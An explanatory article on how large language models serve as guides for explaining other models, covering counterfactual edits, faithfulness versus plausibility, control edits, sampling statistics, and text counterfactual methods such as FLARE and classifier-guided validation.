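# Using large language models to generate explanations of other models: what they contribute and what they cannot verify

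## What it means to explain a model, and where a language model comes in

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data. A modern one may contain millions or billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can tell from reading them why it refused one loan application and granted the next. Explainability research, which many authors call "interpretability", tries to find those reasons. Since about 2023, researchers in this field have increasingly used large language models such as GPT-4 or Claude, which are trained on large amounts of text and can follow written instructions. A language model can suggest which words of a document to change, specify what an image editor should remove from a photograph, plan experiments, describe part of another network, or turn a list of scores into a readable sentence. Anything it suggests about another model is a hypothesis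 that has to be tested with evidence from that model.

### The target, and how much of it one can see

The target model, or target, is the model whose behaviour someone wants to explain. For most purposes, we can treat it as a function f(x) = y that takes an input x and returns an output y. *LLMs as Counterfactual Explanation Modules* (Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues, 2023) uses this notation for text classifiers, which take texts as inputs and return labels from a short fixed list, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. Querying the target means running it on an input and recording the output.

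A target that itself generates text needs a little more care because the same prompt can give different outputs from run to run. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, point out that an apparent effect of changing the prompt may therefore be due to chance. They attach a classifier to the generator, such as one that scores toxicity, and treat the pair as a single system with a simple output. They then ask how changing the prompt shifts the probability of that output, which means running each prompt multiple times and recording how often the output occurs.

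An investigator's options also depend on their access to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three levels. Black-box access means sending inputs and observing outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, or some of its activations (the values its internal units take while it processes an input). White-box access is full access, including all activations, the gradients (how much the output would change if a number inside the model changed slightly) and the ability to train the model further. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of current third-party evaluations.

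### Four kinds of explanation

Feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output. In an example from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. Their method, LIME, needs only black-box access to the target model f. It makes many altered copies of the input, with random words deleted or patches of the image greyed out, and queries f on each. It then looks for a simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). The first term measures how badly g imitates f, with π giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and the second penalises complexity. The weights inside g are the explanation, and they hold at best for inputs near the original. *Enhancing Understanding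 of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes other methods that compute the scores from gradients or attention weights. Sun also notes that scoring words singly can miss pairs that matter only together, as when a name in a claim matches the same name in the evidence for it.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the output to change. The standard definition comes from a paper on European data protection law, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), and has this form: the score was p because the variables V had the values v₁, v₂ and so on; had V taken the values v₁′, v₂′ and so on, with every other variable unchanged, the score would have been p′. The paper's example is an applicant who earned £30,000 and was refused a loan, but would have got it with an income of £45,000.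 Ideally the change is as small as possible, which the paper describes, using a term from philosophy, as the "closest possible world" with a different outcome. It does not insist on the single closest one, because a decision usually has several counterfactuals and the nearest may be of no use to an applicant who cannot change the variable in question.

*A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) states the same idea for text as an optimisation problem: among all texts c for which f(c) = y′, where y′ is the desired output, find the one closest to the original x. We can only tell whether a given edit gives f(c) = y′ by querying f.

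A statement of this kind describes how the target depends on facts outside it, not the target's inner logic, and it need not make sense as a statement about the world. Suppose a model gives people a higher trustworthiness score for being Capricorns (the star sign is an example from Wachter and colleagues). Then "you would have scored lower as a Leo" is a correct explanation of the score, even if star signs have nothing to do with trustworthiness.

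Counterfactuals also depend on the alternative the questioner has in mind. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) uses a reading-comprehension question about how Ann and her children will travel. The passage says that their hosts will meet them at the train station, and the target model predicts "by train". To explain why it did not predict "on foot", MiCE edits the passage so that the hosts meet Ann at her home on foot. Explaining why it did not predict "by car" would require a different edit. Attribution scores don't capture this contrast, because they mark what supports the answer but not what would have produced a particular different one.

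Concept-based explanation uses ideas people recognise, such as stripes, rather than single pixels or words. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) measure how far an image classifier's "zebra" output depends on stripes. An analyst collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, runs the classifier on both, and fits a linear boundary between the two groups of activations in one layer. The direction perpendicular to the boundary represents "striped". Their method, TCAV, then computes whether a small step in that direction would raise the zebra score for each zebra photograph, and reports the share of photographs for which it would. This share describes the whole class, and computing it requires access to the classifier's internals. Any collection of images yields some direction, even a meaningless one, so Kim and colleagues repeat the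 fitting, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and reject concepts whose scores are inconsistent.

The last kind of explanation describes an internal component, such as a neuron, one of the small units that make up a network. A description might read "this neuron responds to the names of months". In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write such descriptions for the neurons of an older model, GPT-2.

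### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be convincing and wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output. One of the paper's cases is a separate text generator trained on explanations written by people. It will produce good-sounding reasons because its training rewarded them, but nothing in its construction ties those reasons to the model being explained.

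A language model asked why another classifier labelled a review "negative" can give a sensible reason that played no part in the classifier's decision. It might point out that the review calls the plot tedious, when the classifier may have reacted to the reviewer's spelling. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about settings like criminal justice, where a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason, and assumes the model made the prediction for that reason. In such settings, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

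Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's ratings of explanations measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, because if the raters understood the model, nobody would need the explanation. An explanation can also help people make better decisions, which Sun calls utility, without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system that highlights random content words when the target model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would trust the nicer-looking explanations, but the highlights would not show what drove the output. Perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach, since every explanation simplifies. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which tasks and inputs.

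The true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, so explanations can't be checked against them directly. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore use a narrower definition of an explanation, as a claim about behaviour that experiments can test. They leave aside the model's internal computation and training data. In one of their cases, a language model misstates the range of numbers that a short piece of code can return. If the parameter names `max` and `min` misled it, renaming them `a` and `b` should make the error rarer, and anyone with black-box access can test this. But two models could respond alike to every edit that anyone tried and still compute their answers differently, though according to Jacovi and Goldberg, much of the literature assumes that models with the same predictions share the same reasoning.

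### The parties and the roles

The guide is the language model that proposes, steers or words the explanation. For images, it is a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. The editor is the system that carries out a proposed change. For text, the guide is usually also the editor. For images, the guide may write an instruction, such as "remove the hat", for a text-guided image editing model to carry out. The target, which is the model being explained, receives both the original and the edited input. The result must then be checked, either by comparing the two outputs directly or by having a person or another language model judge it.

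Terms vary across papers, sometimes confusingly. Ross and colleagues call the target the "predictor", while Karvonen and colleagues use "predictor" for an outside observer that forecasts what the target will do. The table uses the second meaning.

| Role of the guide | What it sees | What it produces | What would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer of edits | An input and the target's output on it | An edited input, or an instruction for an editor | A query on the edited input |
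| Searcher using feedback | The same, plus the target's outputs on earlier edits | A further, improved edit | A query on the final edit, and a comparison with a search that spends as many queries without the guide |
| Experimenter | Samples of the target's behaviour and the results of its own experiments | A hypothesis about the cause, with experiments to support it | The rate of the behaviour with and without the supposed cause, on fresh inputs |
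| Describer of components | Inputs alongside a component's activations | A short description of what the component responds to | The component's activity on new inputs, or the effect of altering it |
| Predictor or judge | An input, the target's output and a proposed change, with or without an explanation | A forecast of the target's new output, or a verdict on the evidence | The target's actual output on the changed input |
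| Narrator | Scores or another technical explanation | The same content in ordinary language | A comparison of the wording with the scores, and of forecasts made with and without it |

A proposer writes its edit before anyone has queried the target model on it, while a searcher uses feedback on which edits changed the target's output to write new ones.

One system often fills several roles. In CHIVE, the pipeline of Karvonen and colleagues, an experimenter runs 5 to 15 edits on a single odd behaviour, sampling new responses from the target for each edit, and an independent judge then reviews the experiments. A separate predictor reads a transcript and a proposed edit and estimates the probability that the edit will change the behaviour. Some predictors may also inspect the target's activations through special tools, but none may run the edit or alter the activations, because that would reveal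 the answer they have to predict. The exercise is based on counterfactual simulatability, which is how far an explanation helps an observer predict the target's output on related, changed inputs. The experimenter also writes an explanation of each behaviour, but Karvonen and colleagues take their evaluation labels from the target's responses and do not treat the explanation as ground truth.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) pairs a narrator with a predictor. The narrator receives the passages that an attribution method selected and must put them into one sentence without adding anything. The predictor guesses the target model's answer to another question about the same text, once without the explanation and once with it. The difference between the two scores measures how useful the explanation is, separately from how fluent it is. *Automated Interpretability and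 Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) has an agent both propose competing hypotheses about what an internal feature responds to and test them on prompts written for the purpose.

Much of this work predates the language models that now do it. In 2014 Martens and Provost looked for the smallest set of words whose removal would reverse a classifier's decision about a document. Later, research teams had people rewrite texts by hand, which Wang and colleagues estimated took four to five minutes and cost about $0.80 per text. Trained generators followed. For MiCE, Ross and colleagues fine-tuned the language model T5, meaning they trained it further for one job, to fill in blanks, and used the target's gradients to choose which words to blank out. Polyjuice, a fine-tuned GPT-2, wrote its edits without reference to any target. *Post-hoc Interpretability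 for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that the target is used only afterwards, to select the edits with the largest effect. From 2023 researchers began to prompt general-purpose models for the same job. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used ChatGPT and several others, and *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) likewise used models without fine-tuning them. Prompting made edits easy to get but connected them less closely to the target. A prompted model often has only the input, the label and a general knowledge of what tends to earn such a label, without the gradients that MiCE used, so the query now matters much more.

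## What a proposed change shows before and after the target is queried

A prompted guide can write a sensible edit after seeing only one input and one output of the target. Two toy classifiers, simple enough to understand completely, make it easier to judge how useful such an edit is before anyone runs it on the target.

### Two classifiers, four reviews

Classifier A uses only sentiment words. It outputs "positive" when a review contains a favourable word such as "gripping" and "negative" when it contains an unfavourable one such as "dull". Classifier B uses only the review's length, and outputs "positive" for every review of more than six words and "negative" for the rest. Training could produce something like B if the long reviews in the data were mostly favourable.

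| Review | Words | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The film was dull." (original) | 4 | negative | negative |
| "The film was gripping." | 4 | positive | negative |
| "The film was gripping from the first scene to the last." | 11 | positive | positive |
| "The film was dull from the first scene to the last." | 11 | negative | positive |

Both classifiers label the original negative. Most guides, if asked for a change that would make the label positive, would replace "dull" with "gripping", which works on A but not on B. A guide that writes fuller sentences might instead produce the eleven-word version, which flips both labels. It would presumably attribute both flips to the word "gripping", which is false for B even though B's label flipped as predicted.

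The last row is a control edit, which leaves out the named change but keeps its side effects. It keeps the seven extra words but drops "gripping", and only B's label changes.

### The argument from limited evidence

The case against trusting an untested edit has three premises.

1. Before anyone runs the target on the edited input x′, the guide has the original input x, the output f(x), and general knowledge about language and about how such models tend to behave.
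2. Many different targets fit all of this, and they give different outputs on x′.
3. The guide's proposal depends only on what it has, plus chance if it samples its answers. It would therefore propose the same edit whichever of those targets it faced.

The proposal is therefore wrong for some of the targets that fit the guide's evidence, and that evidence does not show whether the actual target is one of them.

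The argument depends mostly on the second premise. In the toy case, we can count the patterns of labels that fit the one observation. Three of the four reviews are untested and each can get either of two labels, so there are 2³ = 8 patterns. If someone now runs the eleven-word "gripping" review and gets "positive", four patterns remain. They belong to A, B, a classifier that needs both the favourable word and the length, and a classifier for which either is enough. Only the other two queries can distinguish these classifiers, and the result would still apply only to these four reviews.

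Would the guide do better with more information about the target than one output? Not necessarily. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied what people can infer from attribution scores, which methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients compute from many evaluations of the target. Both methods are "complete", meaning that the scores add up to the gap between the output on this input and the average output on some set of baseline inputs. Both are also "linear": if the target is just a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. Suppose a user sees such a score and wants to know how the output would respond if the feature changed a little. For every complete and linear method, and every class of targets rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions, Bilodeau and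 colleagues prove that any test based on the scores satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour in a target that has it, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting its absence. Both are taken for the worst case in the class. A coin flip gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches the bound. The proof is by construction. For any score and any local behaviour, there is a target that has both, so two targets can have the same score even if one's output rises with the feature and the other's falls.

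The theorem concerns worst cases, so attribution methods might do better on trained networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Some simpler methods, including LIME, did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method beat guessing on images.

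Repeated querying does work. Take a test that runs the target at n random points near x and reports a dependence if the output ever moves by more than ε. It never raises a false alarm, and for a single feature its sensitivity is

1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ,

where δ is the range over which the feature varies and L is a limit on how fast the output can change. With L = 1, δ = 5% and ε = 1%, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. For ten features together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues put the price of 90% at roughly 20,000 queries. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features, which is a good reason to want a guide that guesses well about where to look.

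### Can the guide's expectations stand in for the query?

People train sentiment classifiers to recognise sentiment, so most of them respond to "gripping", and B is unusual. If nine sentiment classifiers in ten behave like A, a guide that proposes the four-word edit will be right nine times in ten, which may be good enough for some purposes.

This is a fair objection to the view that untested edits are worthless, but the target still needs to be queried. The figure of nine in ten could only have come from querying many targets, and it doesn't show whether the present target is an exception. People also tend to ask for explanations when an output has surprised them, and in those cases general expectations have already failed once. In the experiments of Karvonen and colleagues, which concentrate on unexpected behaviour, a strong language model that could read the conversation but not run the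 edit judged about three in four claims correctly, when roughly half the claims were true.

There is a subtler difficulty. A guide can forecast the output correctly and still have the wrong reason. Give A odds of nine to one over B, and suppose the eleven-word "gripping" review comes out positive. By Bayes' rule the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities that each hypothesis gave to the result:

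9 × P(positive | A) / P(positive | B) = 9 × 1/1 = 9.

The forecast was correct, but both hypotheses implied it, so the result does not help decide between them. The control edit would, because A predicts a negative label and B predicts a positive one. A query provides evidence about the cause only when the remaining explanations predict different outputs.

Many guides now have tools, so an agent can call the target, read the result and revise its edit. Even then, it is the target's output that verifies the edit. A "positive" from the target would be equally good evidence that the edit flips the label if someone had produced the same edited review by choosing words at random. For the same reason, the evaluation labels of Karvonen and colleagues are valid whichever model ran the investigation. A more capable investigator helps by finding more interesting behaviours and trying more hypotheses.

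When the target writes free text, that pipeline uses another language model to judge whether each response shows the behaviour in question, so the measurement still depends on a model's judgement. The judging model answers the same yes/no question about every response. The pipeline fixes this question before the experiments start, which at least prevents an investigator from redefining the behaviour once the results are in.

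### Five checks

A flip is one piece of evidence. To support the claim that the target gave its output because of some named feature, an investigator needs to establish five things:

1. The editor made the named change and no other.
2. The output changed.
3. The named change caused the difference, rather than something that came along with it.
4. No smaller change would have been enough.
5. The effect recurs on new inputs.

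Language models are usually good at making a requested change, and somewhat better at adding than at removing. *RewardExplainer* (2026) reports scores for edits to answers that a reward model will grade. A reward model assigns scores to a chatbot's answers, and developers use those scores to train the chatbot. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, plain rewrites by a language model averaged 9.38 out of 10 for adding an attribute and 7.97 for removing one. Random edits averaged 3.17 and 1.82, so the judge did not give every edit a high score. The paper's "evidence-guided" procedure raised the average for removal to 9.32.

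Unrequested changes are harder to check for than requested ones. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rewrite film reviews and found that it also corrected typing errors, which it hadn't been asked to do. In one example, GPT-4o was asked to change whether a review began with a vowel, which should not affect its score. A reward model gave −7.6 to the original, which began "It wsa great to see smoe", and −5.6 to the rewrite, which began "Great to see some". When GPT-4o rewrote the rewrite to begin with "It was" again, the score stayed at −5.6, so the two-point difference came from the spelling rather than the opening vowel.

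No edit to a text changes exactly one thing. Replacing "dull" with "gripping" in the four-word sentence also adds four letters, and a classifier that counted letters might react to that. "The film was tiresome." can serve as a further control because it has as many letters as the "gripping" version, so a classifier that only counted letters would treat the two alike.

Most authors call a proposed change valid if it changes the target's output. If the target always gives the same output to the same input, one query is enough to check this. When the target is a chatbot, the edited input needs a fresh conversation. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) includes this requirement in its definition of validity, because an earlier answer left in view could bias the new one. Whether the label flips also depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5,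 an edit that raises the probability of "positive" from 0.49 to 0.51 flips the label, while one that raises it from 0.01 to 0.45 does not, although the second edit plainly had more influence. If the target returns a score, it is therefore worth recording.

Control edits show whether the intended change caused the flip. In the toy case, the eleven-word "dull" review shows that "gripping" did not cause B's flip. Reber and colleagues in effect automate this idea by comparing the rewritten text with a rewrite of that rewrite, so that both texts contain the language model's usual side effects. In the vowel example, the difference between the original and the first rewrite is two points, and the difference between the first and second rewrites is zero.

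Some behaviours are so unstable that any edit will flip them. Karvonen and colleagues mention a story whose heroine changes from Sarah to Anna after trivial changes to the prompt. An investigator who removed a sentence about the weather and saw the name change might conclude that the weather sentence had determined the name. A control edit that reworded another sentence would correct the mistake, because the name would change then too. Partly for this reason, a separate agent in their pipeline reads a short description of each edit, makes the edit again in its own wording, and checks that the effect recurs. About 90% of the edits passed, and a similar share passed a check that they had changed only one thing.

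Minimality needs a measure of distance. Mayne and colleagues define the excess distance of an edit as how much further it goes than the closest input that flips the output:

excess = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*),

where x* is that closest input. Count one unit for each word replaced or added, and the eleven-word "gripping" review lies eight units from the original. For A the nearest flip is one unit away, so the excess is seven. B needs three extra words, as in "The film was dull from the start.", so for B the excess of the same edit is five. How wasteful an edit is depends on the target, and nobody can read it off the text.

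A valid edit can overshoot, changing the prediction without showing where the decision boundary lies. Mayne and colleagues asked the language model o3 how a house would have to differ for o3 to predict a price above $1.5 million. In 46% of cases, it described the largest house in the dataset, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, which did flip its prediction. They could measure the overshoot exactly because each dataset had only 1,600 to 1,936 possible inputs, and they had run the target on every one. There are too many texts near a given review to list, so the practical substitute is to undo parts of the edit one at a time and query the target after each. If the new label remains without the phrase "from the first scene to the last", the phrase was unnecessary.

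A minimal edit also shows only one way to change the output. For the classifier that needs only a favourable word or sufficient length, the smallest edit that flips the output involves "gripping", but length also matters. In a more serious case, Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from a dataset known to produce biased classifiers, then searched for the smallest changes that would bring each student's score to the average. The suggested changes included race for black students but not for white students, so someone who saw only a white student's explanation would have had no sign that the network used race.

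### The mean effect of an edit

The fifth check asks for more inputs. Make the same kind of edit to n inputs x₁, …, xₙ, score the target's output as 1 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", and average the differences:

mean effect = (1/n) Σ [f(xᵢ′) − f(xᵢ)].

For numerical outputs, such as rewards, the same formula uses the numbers directly. Subtracting the control edit's output instead of the original's isolates the effect of the named change. Suppose we turn many short reviews that use "dull" into long ones that use "gripping". Measured against the originals, the mean effect is 1 for both classifiers. Measured against controls that are long but keep "dull", it is 1 for A and 0 for B.

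Reber and colleagues want the ideal form of the same quantity, the average treatment effect, which is the expected change in the score if only the attribute went from absent to present. They estimate it by averaging the difference in score between rewrites and rewrites of rewrites. Their proof that this works assumes that the side effects of rewriting do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add to the score without interacting with the attribute. The classifier that needs both a favourable word and length breaks the second assumption. For that classifier, "gripping" has an effect of 1 in long reviews and 0 in short ones, a difference that a single average would hide.

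One of their experiments comes close to the example of A and B. They asked how much the length of a review affects DistilBERT, a small language model trained here to classify sentiment, and expected the effect to be about zero. From a collection of film reviews, they built a series of datasets of 9,374 reviews each, strengthening the correlation between length and favourable sentiment from one dataset to the next. Comparing the average score of long reviews with that of short ones gave larger effects as the correlation grew, because the difference in scores reflected sentiment. Estimates from single rewrites were near zero but fell further below it as the correlation grew, while those from double rewrites stayed near zero throughout. DistilBERT is therefore not like B, although comparing average scores would have made it look that way.

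The same thing seems to have happened with real reward models, which have a reputation for favouring long answers. Reber and colleagues estimate a much smaller effect of length than the obvious comparison gives, and suggest that the supposed bias may be mainly an artefact of that comparison. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice for this better measurement cost only about $60. The measurement still depends on people judging the rewrites reasonable, since there is no true counterfactual text to compare them with.

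### When the same input gives different outputs

When the target samples its answers, comparing one response from before the edit with one from after it proves little, as Goethals and colleagues warned. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) instead test whether the distribution of possible responses differs before and after the edit.

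Suppose a chatbot recommends a film in 9 of 30 responses to the original prompt and in 18 of 30 responses to the edited one. The rates are 0.3 and 0.6, and the standard error of the difference is

√(0.6 × 0.4/30 + 0.3 × 0.7/30) = √0.015 ≈ 0.12.

The estimated effect is 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 54. The edit probably affects how often the target makes the recommendation, but it could be a minor influence or the main one. With 10 responses to each prompt and the same rates, the interval would run from −12 to 72, so the edit might have made the recommendation less common. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many responses.

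We can also test the difference by shuffling. If the edit had no effect, the labels "original" and "edited" would be arbitrary, so we can deal the 60 responses at random into two groups of 30 and see how often the 27 recommendations split at least as unevenly as 18 to 9. They do so 3.7% of the time. Rauba and colleagues use the same method for outputs that don't reduce to yes or no. They turn each response into a vector that represents its meaning and compute the similarity of pairs of responses, both within the original batch and between the two batches. They then measure how far apart these two sets of similarities are. Reshuffling the responses shows how large a gap chance alone would produce, without querying the target again. The size of the gap also measures the effect, which is useful because with enough responses even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. A negative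 result means only that the test found no change in meaning by this measure of similarity.

Trying many edits creates a further problem, and a language model can produce edits almost without limit. Suppose a guide tries 15 edits, none of which has any effect, and tests each one independently with a 5% chance of a false positive. The probability that at least one appears to work is

1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.54.

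A guide that reports only its best edit will therefore have a significant result to report more often than not, even if none of the edits has an effect. Fifteen tests is a realistic number, since the experimenter of Karvonen and colleagues may run that many on a single behaviour. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/15, or about 0.3%. The result of 18 against 9, at 3.7%, is no longer significant at that threshold. When all the edits share one batch of original responses, the tests aren't independent and 54% is no longer exact, but the problem remains. An alternative is to pick the best edit on one set of responses and measure its effect on a fresh set.

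Karvonen and colleagues use wide margins to guard against noise. They count an edit as changing the behaviour only if the rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it only if the rate moves by at most 15. They discard everything in between. With 30 responses on each side, a difference of 50 points is more than four standard errors, which chance will rarely produce even over 15 attempts. The lower threshold is less reliable, because with the rates in the example, a true effect of 30 points would show up as 15 or less about one time in nine. The test also leaves out the causes of rarer behaviour, since an edit that completely removes a behaviour seen in 30% of responses moves the rate by only 30 points.

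Sampling more responses to the same prompt does not help with the fifth check, because even three thousand responses to one review show the edit's effect on that review only. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a sample from a larger, unseen population, and the same reasoning applies to edited inputs. If the effect of an edit varies from input to input with standard deviation s, the standard error of the mean effect is s/√n, where n is the number of inputs.

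### Changes too small to explain anything

Requiring only that an edit be small can lead to very poor explanations. An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies it. To find one, an attacker looks for the input x′ closest to the original x for which f(x′) is the desired wrong label. Browne and Swift (2020) point out in *Semantics and explanation* that the same optimisation problem defines a counterfactual explanation. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identify conditions under which popular methods for the two tasks are equivalent, and derive limits on how far apart their solutions can be.

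A higher income that would have secured a loan seems to explain the refusal, but invisible noise that changes an image's label seems to explain nothing. Wachter and colleagues, who recognised that counterfactual explanations overlap with adversarial examples, offered two reasons for the difference. Most adversarial methods make tiny changes to many variables, whereas a readable explanation changes only a few. The altered images also fall slightly outside the range of real images, so they don't describe a possible world. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) makes a similar distinction based on purpose, since an attacker wants a change that people can't see and an explainer wants one that is short and plain.

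Browne and Swift reject both of Wachter and colleagues' reasons. Other researchers had already shown that an easily visible change to a single pixel is often enough to make a network misclassify an image, and no change involves fewer variables. Adversarial images can also exist in the real world, since they can keep working after someone prints them and photographs the prints with a cheap camera. Browne and Swift argue that the difference is whether the changed variable means something to people, as income does and the brightness of one pixel does not.

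Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, separates the two in another way. An adversarial example has to be misclassified, judged by the true label, but needn't be the closest input that changes the output. A counterfactual explanation has to be as close as possible to the original input, and the new output may be right or wrong. This seems correct as a definition of an attack, but it doesn't sort edits by how much they explain. When B labels "The film was dull from the first scene to the last." positive, it misclassifies the review, yet no other sentence in the table reveals as much about B. Similarly, in one of Freiesleben's own examples, a loan applicant gets the credit by claiming two more pets than she has, which tricks the system but also shows very clearly that it takes the number of pets into account.

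Even imperceptible changes provide some information about the target. Freiesleben cites an argument by Ilyas and colleagues that adversarial examples exploit patterns that predict the label in the training data but that people don't use. If that is right, a change that flips the target's prediction may accurately reflect what drives the target. But people couldn't recognise those patterns in the next image, so the change won't help them predict what the target will do there.

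The toy example shows how a search for the smallest edit can go wrong. Suppose that A defaults to "positive" when it finds no sentiment word it knows, and that the two l's in "dull" are replaced with capital i's. The review looks the same in many typefaces, but A no longer recognises the word, and the label flips. This edit changes fewer characters than the one that puts in "gripping", so a search for the smallest change would select it. An engineer would be glad to know about the weakness, but the reviewer would learn nothing about why the classifier called the review negative.

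Requiring the guide to put its change into words offers some protection, because anyone can test "replace the unfavourable adjective with a favourable one" on other reviews. The protection is weaker with images, because the editor that carries out an instruction such as "remove the hat" can alter pixels all over the picture, and the target may be responding to those changes. A suitable control is to have the editor redraw the picture with the hat still on.

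## Proposing edits to text

One prompt is enough to have a language model rewrite a document so that a classifier changes its label. Methods built on this prompt differ mainly in how much information the guide gets about the target before it writes. Most of the experiments use the same few tasks. IMDb contains film reviews labelled positive or negative. AG News contains short news articles labelled world, sports, business or science/technology. SNLI contains pairs of sentences, labelled by whether the first (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. The targets are mostly small classifiers fine-tuned from BERT, a 2018 language model, or one of its relatives.

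### Guides that see only the label

FLARE, the 2023 pipeline of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, has three steps. First, the guide receives the text, a task description and the target's label, and lists the "latent features" behind that label, which are high-level properties such as tone or ambiguity. Next, it identifies the words in the text that carry each feature. Finally, it rewrites the text, changing as few of those words as possible. Given a hostile film review, the guide might list a contemptuous tone, trace it to "tedious" and "waste", and replace those two words. It bases these choices on its own interpretation of the review, and the label is its only information about the target.

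With DistilBERT as the target, Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared this pipeline with a plain request for a minimal edit. The extra steps helped some guides and hindered others. With ChatGPT 3.5, the pipeline flipped 85.6% of film reviews, against 59.2% for the plain request, but only 34.0% of SNLI pairs, against 56.4%. GPT-4 did better with the plain request on both film reviews (99.6% against 96.8%) and SNLI (78.0% against 69.6%). In 13 of 15 combinations of guide and task, the pipeline changed less of the text than the plain request did. Weaker guides sometimes did the wrong task. When asked for a counterfactual version of a sentence pair about adults eating on a tile floor, Llama 2 7B wrote that they would have been more comfortable standing on carpet.

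The experiment left out texts that the target had misclassified, and the prompt described the label as correct. Knowledge of what makes a review negative helps a guide explain a correct "negative" label, but it helps much less when the target is wrong.

The group's next method, FIZLE, comes from *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*. In one version, the guide names the important words and then edits the text. In the other, it makes a minimal edit without naming the words first. Naming the words is unreliable with a small model. In *FITCF*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) tested this step on AG News with Llama3-8B and found that in 64.5% of cases, some of the "important words" did not occur in the article.

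### Giving the guide the target's important words

One remedy is to get the important words from the target. *Guiding LLMs to Generate High-Fidelity and High-Quality Counterfactual Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2025) does this with classifier-guided generation (CGG), which uses the target's gradients to find the 25% of words that most influence its label, then prompts the guide to change them. The paper's other method, classifier-guided validation (CGV), uses the target to filter edits. The guide writes five edits of a film review, or ten of an SNLI pair, and the target labels each one. CGV then keeps the smallest edit that gets the desired label.

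The filter (CGV) worked much better than the word list (CGG). With Llama 3.1 8B as the guide, a plain request flipped 45% of SNLI pairs, the word list 40% and the filter 84%. Combining the two methods flipped 73%, so the word list made the filter's candidates worse. The other two guides, Llama 2 7B and GPT-4o-mini, also did slightly worse on SNLI with the word list than with a plain request. On film reviews the word list helped a little, but there was less room for improvement.

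Nguyen and colleagues report that the guides changed between 70% and 75% of the important words, up from at most 40%, so the guides had not ignored the list. But changing an important word does not always change the meaning. In one failed edit, Llama 2 replaced the important word "standing" with "stands" in "a young man standing outside a laundromat", which left the meaning the same. A list of important words also does not show which changes would produce a different label.

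CGV's advantage comes partly from having more attempts. If every attempt on an SNLI pair had an independent 45% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 1 − 0.55¹⁰ ≈ 99.7% of the time. The actual figure was 84%, so for some pairs none of the guide's edits worked. The ten edits sampled for each of those pairs were presumably variations on much the same mistake.

FitCF, the main method of Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, uses attributions to find the words that are important to a BERT classifier. The guide uses these words to edit a varied set of texts from the dataset. FitCF then runs BERT on the edited texts and filters out those that don't change its label. The rest become worked examples in the prompt for the text that needs explaining. The number of examples seems to matter. With Qwen2.5-72B as the guide on AG News, the reported flip rate was 39% to 77% with ten examples,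 depending on the attribution method, and 18% or less with five.

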